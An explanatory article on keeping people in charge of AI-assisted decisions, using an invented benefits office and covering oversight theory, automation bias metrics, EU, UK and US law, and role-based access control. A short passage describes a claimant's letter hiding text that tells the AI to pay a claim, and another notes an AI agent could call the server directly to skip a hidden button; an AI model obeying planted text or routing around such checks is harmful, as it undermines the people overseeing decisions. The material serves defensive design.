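# Enforcing human oversight of AI decisions through access control and interface design

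## What does it mean for a person to decide when an AI has already recommended?

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Much of it concerns AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system supplies a recommendation, score or draft before a person decides a case. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, hospitals use them to read scans, and lenders use them to judge credit applications. Many organisations have a rule that the AI only recommends and a member of staff decides. A rule that exists only on paper depends on people following it, but software can partly enforce it. Access control limits who may act, for instance by letting only certain staff approve a refusal. Logging records each change in a case's status, with a name and a time. Interface restrictions limit what users can do on screen,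 for instance by disabling a button until the user has opened the file.

For example, a benefits office might receive a few hundred claims a day. An AI system reads each claim with its supporting documents and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker, the reviewer, examines the recommendation and accepts, changes or rejects it. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. A supervisor handles exceptions, such as claims whose documents contradict each other. An administrator manages the software's accounts, permissions and deadlines, and is not supposed to have any say over claims.

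The office is invented, but real ones closely resemble it. Michigan uses an AI tool called MiCARA to look for errors in applications for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before staff approve them. Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes similar purchases in Nevada and West Virginia, and quotes a Michigan spokesperson: "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." The tool processed 17,500 cases in three months. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, and the ACLU of Michigan has requested records to find out what evidence and safeguards lie behind it, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The spokesperson's statement may well be accurate about who signs, but it does not describe what the specialist does before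 signing.

Finalising a decision means taking the step that gives it effect, which here is issuing the letter or releasing the payment. A claimant loses the money when the refusal goes out, not when the AI recommends it or the caseworker types a note agreeing. If the office wants a person to decide, a person at least has to finalise the decision.

The AI can end up making the decisions without anyone having authorised it to. Suppose the office falls behind, and the administrator, trying to meet its deadlines, adds a setting that automatically issues any recommendation nobody has touched for five working days. Caseworkers can still stop any refusal, but in a bad month most refusals may go out without anyone having looked at them. The office has then changed its policy on who decides by changing one setting. A bulk approval button can have a similar effect. If a caseworker ticks sixty recommendations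 and approves them with a single click, her name is on all of them, though she may have read only three. A pre-selected answer is less noticeable. The screen opens with "refuse" already chosen and the letter already drafted, so agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a new letter and a written reason. The caseworker can still disagree, but the AI's answer has become the default.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if that person performs the last step. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself.

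### Gates and switches

Unlike bulk approval and the pre-selected answer, the automatic timeout removes the need for a person altogether. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account of human involvement on this difference. They define a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and they call this person a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, and they call this person a switch.

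If the caseworker stays at home and the software needs her approval for every claim, no letters go out. Under the timeout, all of them do. An older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels. On one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents a difference in kind as a difference in degree. The benefits office example supports their objection, because a staff shortage makes claimants wait if approval is required but lets wrong refusals take effect under the timeout.

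A supervisor also has to be able to stop a decision before it takes effect. This is possible if they review the day's letters before the evening dispatch. If they instead sample last month's refusals, they can get the system adjusted for next month, but the sampled refusals have already taken effect.

Baum and Laux argue that it is not enough for the office to require an approval step, because that step may supply no oversight at all. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the AI's risks. Such a person stands outside the process, whereas a caseworker whose approval the process requires is part of it. There is also a practical problem, which is that a caseworker who clicks "approve" on every claim without judgement still meets the definition of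 being in the loop.

An obvious objection to the definition is that a caseworker who reads every file and declines to sign the bad ones is surely overseeing the AI, wherever she stands in the causal chain. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. Where the office has nobody else to act as overseer, they suggest having a structurally independent person review patterns across many decisions, or having the system flag disagreements between the caseworker's judgement and an independent benchmark.

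The practical point still holds despite the objection, because it does not depend on how one defines "oversight". Software can prevent any refusal from going out without a caseworker's click, but it can work perfectly even when she isn't thinking about the case.

### Four conditions, and how far software reaches

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

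Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference. The caseworker needs an override that changes the outcome. A "disagree" button that files her objection while the refusal goes out anyway would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Software is good at securing causal power because it can hold every refusal until an authorised caseworker acts, and then carry out her decision. However, it cannot stop a manager from taking that power away by other means. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

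Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the AI has done, what might be wrong with it, what the caseworker can do about that and what would follow. Software can help by showing the payslips next to the recommendation or marking the figures that drove it. It can also keep the button disabled until she has opened the documents, but she may open them without understanding them. Sometimes nobody in the organisation understands the system well enough to explain it to her, and redesigning her screen cannot fix that. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined home-based care benefits, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked.

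Self-control here means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. A caseworker whose attention has drifted by the 140th claim may lack it even though every button works. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseeing a university admissions system who has the power, knowledge and self-control but makes things worse by deliberately overriding high rankings of applicants of colour.

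Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one affects. The five technical design factors all affect causal power or epistemic access. None of the five affects self-control or intentions, which depend on such things as training, exhaustion, motivation and job design. The paper does not present the list as exhaustive. A program could also cap the number of claims a caseworker receives in an hour, which should help her pay attention, but even a well-rested caseworker can choose not to look at a claim.

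Intentions are harder to secure through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interfaces, says that designers may be unable to prevent ineffective oversight by people with conflicting interests or ill intentions, and suggests making the work motivating and satisfying. Controls can even make intentions worse. If the caseworker has to file a report only when she overrides the AI, she has a reason to agree with it, a possibility that Sterz and colleagues raise as a hypothesis. Financial incentives can have the same effect on a whole agency. US states with high SNAP error rates will soon have to cover part of the cost of benefits, and an attorney for the ACLU of Michigan told Michigan Public that he worries about AI where there are incentives to deny benefits in error.

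Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If so, a caseworker who could not have known that a refusal was wrong is not morally responsible for it, even though the log shows her name and the time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do it.

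Software can ensure that an authorised person acted and help ensure that she was shown the relevant evidence, but it cannot ensure that she exercised judgement.

### Automation bias, and how to count it

A person's judgement can be lost to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*) and to discount contrary information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or in spite of that information. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

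In the benefits office, the AI might recommend refusing a claim because it has read an annual income as a monthly one. The caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing the claim even though the payslip in the file shows the mistake. The AI might also recommend granting a claim when a letter in the file shows that the claimant has moved away and no longer qualifies. The caseworker makes an error of omission by not checking the file because the AI raised no flag.

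Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that mistaken agreement with an automated output counts as automation bias only if evidence against the output was available. If the file contained no payslip, the caseworker made a mistake but showed no bias. They also think that errors due to an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, which matters if an office is inclined to blame its staff. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she is aware of it and follows the output anyway. The two forms seem to call for different remedies. Putting the payslip in the middle of the screen may help a caseworker who would not have opened it, but it does little for one who reads it and concludes that the computer must be right.

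People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. A measure of review therefore has to count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the correct ones that they override. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override, and the override rate is the share of all recommendations that they override.

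Suppose the AI recommends granting or refusing each of 100 claims, and 90 of its recommendations are correct and 10 are wrong. Two caseworkers each review all 100. Because they can only grant or refuse a claim, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a correct one creates an error.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 10) | 8 | 1 |
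| Correct recommendations overridden (of 90) | 2 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 18 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell A and B apart. But A cut the AI's ten errors to four, while B raised them to eighteen, which is what we would expect if B had overridden one claim in ten at random.

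More generally, suppose the AI is wrong on a share *e* of claims, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*. The share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review improves on the unaided AI only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the AI errs on 10% of claims, the catch rate has to be more than 9 times the false override rate. When it errs on 1%, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times as high. Human review is less likely to improve on a more accurate AI because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override by mistake.

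This arithmetic treats all errors as equal, but a wrongful refusal usually harms a family more than an overpayment harms an agency. The headline SNAP error rate leaves out people wrongly denied, whom the programme counts separately. A finance expert told Blake that a state could therefore improve its numbers while an eligible family goes without benefits. An office would benefit from calculating the rates for grants and refusals separately.

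The office can easily calculate the override rate, because the log already records what the AI recommended and what the caseworker did. A rate near zero is ambiguous, since it could mean that the AI is excellent or that caseworkers are rubber-stamping, routinely approving recommendations without examining them. To tell which, the office needs the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override, and someone has to determine independently which recommendations were wrong.

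## When does the law require a person to decide?

Several laws require organisations to involve a person in some decisions. Depending on the law, it can require that a person takes part, that she has the authority to change the outcome, or that her review catches the AI's mistakes.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them a benefit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

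The benefits office's automatic timeout for untouched claims would fall under Article 22. The office would probably need a law that authorises it.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated even if a caseworker clicks to complete it. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

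In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weightings, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because if scoring did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

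A benefits office that buys risk scores from a vendor could be in the same position. The legally relevant decision may already have happened before the claim reaches the caseworker, and her signature would not change that. But a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove that caseworkers draw strongly on the score, because a caseworker who works through every file and then agrees with an accurate score is not doing so.

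### The UK's safeguards and their limit

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may take most significant decisions by solely automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must provide the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act had "decimated" protection against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

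Article 22C does not apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement" because the Act defines a solely automated decision as one without it. The reason is presumably that someone whose case a person has already considered does not need to ask for human intervention. But a claimant in that position also loses the Article 22C rights to information and to contest the decision, even if the AI's recommendation largely determined it. She may have other ways to challenge it, such as an ordinary benefits appeal.

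An office therefore has a reason to describe its caseworkers' involvement as meaningful, and the Act provides little basis for checking that description. It requires anyone assessing the involvement to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this weakness in a report of 14 September 2026, concluding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) reports the committee's position that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on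 that view in the time available. Without this requirement, a well-informed caseworker whose manager forbids overrides could pass the committee's test.

The committee wants Parliament to strengthen the UK GDPR safeguards and pass a dedicated AI Bill, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The government's reply was due by 14 November, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor note in *AI & Human Rights* (2026). The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

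English public law may cover part of the gap that Article 22C leaves. In the *Tameside* case, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs to answer the question he is legally required to decide. Huq argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, this duty should extend to whether the AI system is suitable and reliable. A benefits authority that relied heavily on a tool without finding out how often it misreads payslips would then be open to challenge, even if its caseworkers signed off each decision carefully. Such a challenge would be hard to win, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because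 the more an authority relies on AI, the more it needs information about the AI's reliability to decide rationally.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR and its UK counterpart regulate decisions about people, while the EU AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and leaves the GDPR's rules in place. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of the relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. An authority cannot take its tool out of this category by having caseworkers approve every recommendation. The European Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, treat human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status and does not affect whether a system has that status.

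*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
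- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

None of these provisions requires a person to approve each decision. Article 14 generally requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, which lets a person step in, rather than a gate, which lets nothing happen until a person acts. Read alone, Article 14 might even allow the benefits office's five-day timeout, provided that caseworkers could stop any refusal, but the GDPR is an obstacle.

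The exception is remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Whether two verifiers catch more errors than one is an empirical question. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this requirement by deeming it disproportionate. These exemptions cover some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

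The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may look because it only concerns awareness. A provider might meet it with clear warnings and good training material, but a caseworker who knows what automation bias is may still approve the refusal with the misread payslip. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for mitigating the bias as split asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness, but the deployer sets the caseload, the deadlines and the consequences of disagreeing.

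*Article 26*, also in the Commission's edition, sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Within these limits it may organise its staff as it likes. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many teams point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, what she has the authority to decide, which events should trigger an intervention and how to escalate a case. Most of these details can go into an access control system as well as a policy document.

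The Act's training duty has been weaker since July 2026. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter duty to choose competent and trained overseers, but it does not apply yet.

### Logs, dates and missing standards

*Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. A benefits tool's log could contain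 every input, output and error message and omit which caseworker approved a refusal, so an office that wants to reconstruct what its caseworkers did will have to log more than Article 12 spells out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system-level logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight.

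The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits, hiring or credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office installed its tool in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, it could have until then to comply.

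One reason for the delay, according to the regulation, is that technical standards arrived late. Standards matter because "effectively overseen" is hard to test, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment as a draft in May 2026. The draft of its companion on human oversight followed in August, and DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 7 October. Following either draft does not give a provider the presumption of compliance.

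The contents list of the oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), suggests that the draft will go further than the Act's wording. It has separate entries for awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, and technically preventing biometric identifications that nobody has reviewed. If the testing clause stays in the final version, providers may have to produce evidence about how people behave with their systems. The drafting has drawn criticism, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

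### Clinicians' decisions in US state law

Some US states specify the profession of the person who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source, a phrase broad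 enough to include an AI system.

Both statutes work like role restrictions in software. An insurer can give permission to issue medical-necessity denials only to the accounts of qualified clinicians, and not to the AI's own account. The statutes deliberately focus on adverse decisions. A wrong AI recommendation to refuse a treatment may harm the patient's health, while a wrong recommendation to pay for one costs the insurer money.

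The qualification is easy to enforce because a program can check a licence against a register. Arizona's requirement of individual review also rules out signing denials in batches, as some insurers' doctors have done. But software cannot enforce independent judgement here any more than it can in the benefits office.

### Presence, authority and results

The table compares what each law requires of the human part of a decision.

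| Law | Must a person take part in each decision? | Must she have authority? | Must her review catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the regulators' guidelines | No, though SCHUFA makes heavy reliance on a score relevant |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No, but safeguards apply if nobody is meaningfully involved | The Act does not spell this out | No |
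| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification, with exemptions | Yes | No set level, though effective oversight must be possible |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, for medical-necessity determinations | Yes, a licence and clinical competence | No, though insurers must periodically review the tool's performance |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, for medical-necessity denials | Yes, as medical director | No, though she must exercise independent judgement |

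All five laws specify more about the reviewer's position than about her results, because a court can establish from documents who signed a refusal and what powers she had, but not her catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement of effective oversight. Words such as "meaningful" and "independent" concern the quality of the review, but none of these laws specifies a catch rate.

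### From a duty to a list of checks

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* comes closer to measuring results. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so it would not bind a national benefits office, and the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance test.

An auditor can check for several signs of a reviewer's authority. Her task description should state that she may override the system, and the override button should be easy to reach. She should also be able to halt the whole system if she suspects a systemic fault, without risking reprisals. In the Polish employment offices, an auditor could have found formal authority to override even though some managers discouraged or prohibited it, so protection from reprisals is at least as important as the task description.

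Other items concern reviewers' working conditions. Institutions should cap the workload for each shift, keep reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and rotate them to prevent habituation. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, more than one person should review the case independently, with a documented way to resolve disagreements. Software can enforce most of these conditions. For example, a case management system can stop assigning claims once a caseworker reaches her limit, and can hide reviewers' answers from each other.

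The EDPS's most unusual recommendations are its checks on results. It recommends that institutions define indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and report them to management. Institutions should regularly insert artificial anomalies where this is safe, and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. They should also periodically test how reviewers decide without the system's help, and audit a sample of logged decisions (for example, 10%) that includes both positive and negative outcomes. The benefits office could add twenty claims with a misread income to the real ones, block any letters about them, and count how many its caseworkers catch to estimate their detection rate.

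The checklist sets no minimum for any of these figures. An institution could truthfully tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers caught only one planted error in ten. Neither of the checklist's two example indicators measures the false override rate, so an office that relied on them alone could reward caseworkers for rejecting too many of the system's outputs. However, if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS says the institution should not put it into production before dealing with the risks.

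## How can access rights control who finalises a decision?

A benefits office can stop its AI from finalising claims by denying the AI's account permission to do so. The AI can still recommend a refusal, but the software rejects any attempt by that account to issue the refusal letter. Access rights can also allow only caseworkers to finalise ordinary claims and prevent the administrator from finalising any claim.

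The usual method is role-based access control, in which people hold permissions only through their roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed it in *Role-Based Access Controls* as an alternative to letting users decide who else may use the files they control. They considered this unsuitable for many organisations because staff often do not own the information they work with. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting her pass that authority to a nurse. Likewise, a caseworker should not be able to lend her power to refuse claims to a colleague or an AI assistant. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, a version combining their model with one by Ravi Sandhu and colleagues became a US standard in 2004.

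### Users, roles and permissions

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) define the combined model in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. A user is a person, although they note that the term could also cover machines or autonomous agents. A role is a job function, such as caseworker. A permission is approval to perform an operation on one or more objects, such as finalising ordinary claims. The user assignment relation, *UA*, records which users hold which roles, and the permission assignment relation, *PA*, records which permissions belong to which roles.

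When a caseworker logs in, she starts a session and activates some or all of her roles. In slightly simplified form, the system then applies two conditions:

- A role *r* can be active in session *s* only if (user(*s*), *r*) is in *UA*.
- Session *s* can perform operation *o* on object *x* only if some role *r* that is active in *s* has the permission (*o*, *x*), which means that ((*o*, *x*), *r*) is in *PA*.

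If a caseworker tries to finalise an exception, such as a claim with contradictory documents, the system checks the permissions of her only active role, "caseworker", does not find (finalise, exception), and refuses the request. Because permissions belong to the role rather than the individual, the office can give a new caseworker the same permissions by assigning that one role.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn note that "only if" allows further restrictions. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role but may use only some of its permissions. An office can likewise add conditions that roles alone cannot express, such as whether a caseworker has already worked on the claim.

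They also attach permissions to whole transactions, because permission to read or write a file is too coarse. A bank teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor correcting one may need to write to the same files. In the benefits office, correcting an income figure and refusing a claim both change the claim's record, so a general permission to edit claims would allow both.

### A permission table for the benefits office

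| Action | AI service account | Caseworker | Supervisor | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claims and documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write a recommendation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refer a claim to a supervisor as an exception | No | Yes | No | No |
| Return an exception to the ordinary queue | No | No | Yes | No |
| Finalise an ordinary claim | No | Yes | No | No |
| Finalise an exception | No | No | Yes | No |
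| Change software settings | No | No | No | Yes |

The table follows the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires (Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, 1975). The AI needs to read documents and write recommendations, so its account can do only that. If a claimant uploads a letter with hidden text telling the AI to pay the claim, the AI might recommend payment, but it cannot release the money.

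The office could tell the AI in its prompt never to finalise a claim, but this gives much weaker protection than access rights because a model can misread an instruction or follow a conflicting one. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for security teams at financial institutions. The AI agents read a profile of the organisation, including its escalation contacts and classification rules, but nothing in the profile can grant a permission. The software takes permissions from a separate object and denies any request that arrives without one.

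Every "No" in the table should be the default setting. If the office starts using the software to recover overpayments, nobody should be able to finalise a recovery until someone grants the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this arrangement because people tend to notice its mistakes. A caseworker who lacks a permission she needs will complain, whereas nobody may notice that the AI has one it shouldn't.

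The 2001 model supports role hierarchies, in which a senior role acquires the permissions of the roles below it. If supervisors acquired caseworkers' permissions this way, a supervisor could handle a claim as a caseworker, refer it to herself as an exception and finalise it.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no single person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar principle, separation of privilege, which they trace to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security specified which user could run which program on which data, and required the system to enforce separation of duties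 user by user. Ferraiolo and Kuhn applied the rule to roles instead of individual users, since many employees do the same job and need the same rights.

The static form of the rule restricts which roles a person may hold. Ferraiolo and colleagues write it as a pair (*R*, *n*), where *R* is a set of roles and no user may hold *n* or more of them. The benefits office could choose the set {caseworker, supervisor, administrator} and *n* = 2, so that nobody could hold two of these roles. The system checks the constraint whenever someone assigns a role. The constraint cannot sensibly apply to two roles if one inherits from the other, and the 2001 proposal rules out that combination.

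Static separation can be too rigid for a small office where one person has to cover two jobs. Dynamic separation lets that person hold both roles but limits when she can use them. For dynamic separation in the 2001 model, the pair (*R*, *n*) means that no session may have *n* or more roles from *R* active at once. For example, a shop employee may be both cashier and cashier supervisor, but she has to drop the cashier role, which means closing her cash drawer, before she can approve corrections to a drawer.

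Preventing a user from having both roles active in one session is not strict enough for benefit claims. An employee could prepare a claim as a caseworker, log out, log back in as a supervisor and approve her own work. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version of dynamic separation prevents this by letting one person both initiate and authorise payments, but never authorise a payment she initiated. The system therefore has to check the user's identity as well as her role. For claims, the condition is that user *u* may finalise claim *k* only if *u* did not help prepare *k*.

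The office still has to decide who counts as an author. If the AI writes the recommendation and a caseworker finalises it, the author and the approver are already different accounts, so the rule adds nothing. It matters once a person has contributed to the claim, for instance by correcting the income figure.

A rule that nobody may finalise a decision they wrote can make disagreeing with the AI slower than agreeing with it. A caseworker who replaces the AI's refusal with a grant has arguably written the new decision, so a colleague would have to finalise it. If she accepts the refusal, she can finalise it alone. Requiring a report only for overrides would have a similar effect. The office could avoid this imbalance by making the second signature depend on how the decision affects the claimant, whether or not the caseworker agreed with the AI.

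### Why the server has to make the check

Hiding the button is the simplest way to keep a caseworker from finalising an exception, but it only prevents accidents. The button sends a message to the server, and someone with modest technical skill, or an AI agent that calls the server directly, can send the same message without it. Saltzer and Schroeder note that features people can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes very well but have little value as protection.

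When a request to refuse a claim arrives, the server should:

1. Confirm which account sent it.
2. Look up which roles are active and whether any of them has the permission.
3. Read the claim's category and authors from its own records, because a dishonest request could label an exception as ordinary.
4. Carry out the refusal only if every check succeeds.

The server has to check permissions for every request by every route, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. The office's software might also issue letters through a nightly job, an import tool or a database console. The five-day timeout that finalises untouched recommendations is one such route. If the timeout's account has to pass the same check, the server refuses it, because no non-human account has permission to finalise. But the timeout bypasses the check if it writes directly to the table of outgoing letters.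 The server also has to discard saved role information when it goes out of date, for example when someone recorded as a caseworker at nine o'clock changes jobs at noon.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for document collections that AI agents consult, includes a case-level rule enforced on the server. The benefits office could use such a collection for the guidance its AI reads, where one wrong income threshold could affect hundreds of recommendations. New documents start as drafts, which agents cannot use. A reviewer can publish a draft unless she wrote it. Because reviewers can also edit, separating the two roles would not stop them from publishing their own drafts, so the software has to compare the names of the author and the publisher. It makes this check in the interface through which programs change a document's status, so a faulty or malicious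 screen cannot bypass the rule.

The rule has gaps, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It applies only in "governed" mode. The default is "ungoverned" mode, in which the software approves new documents automatically. One line of configuration sets the mode, so anyone who can edit that line can presumably turn the rule off. The specification does not require every program to enforce roles, and a simple program that reads the files straight from disk can detect only whether a document is a draft. The system also does not verify the identity of the people or agents using it, or protect against a reviewer who approves misinformation. The paper's experiments measure how well agents retrieve documents, so they don't show whether the second person notices errors.

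### Matching the signature to the stakes

Under tiered approval, whose signature an action needs depends on its consequences and how easily someone can reverse it. Requiring two signatures on everything would be slow, and staff would spend most of their effort on trivial steps. Fatouros and colleagues use three tiers for AI agents that investigate security incidents.

| Tier | Typical actions | Approval |
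|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible steps such as summarising or looking up information | None |
| 2 | Actions of medium impact, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or that affect customers | A named person's explicit approval, with a recorded justification |

In one worked example, an AI agent examines an email that seems to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its own confidence at 0.71, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so an analyst has to countersign.

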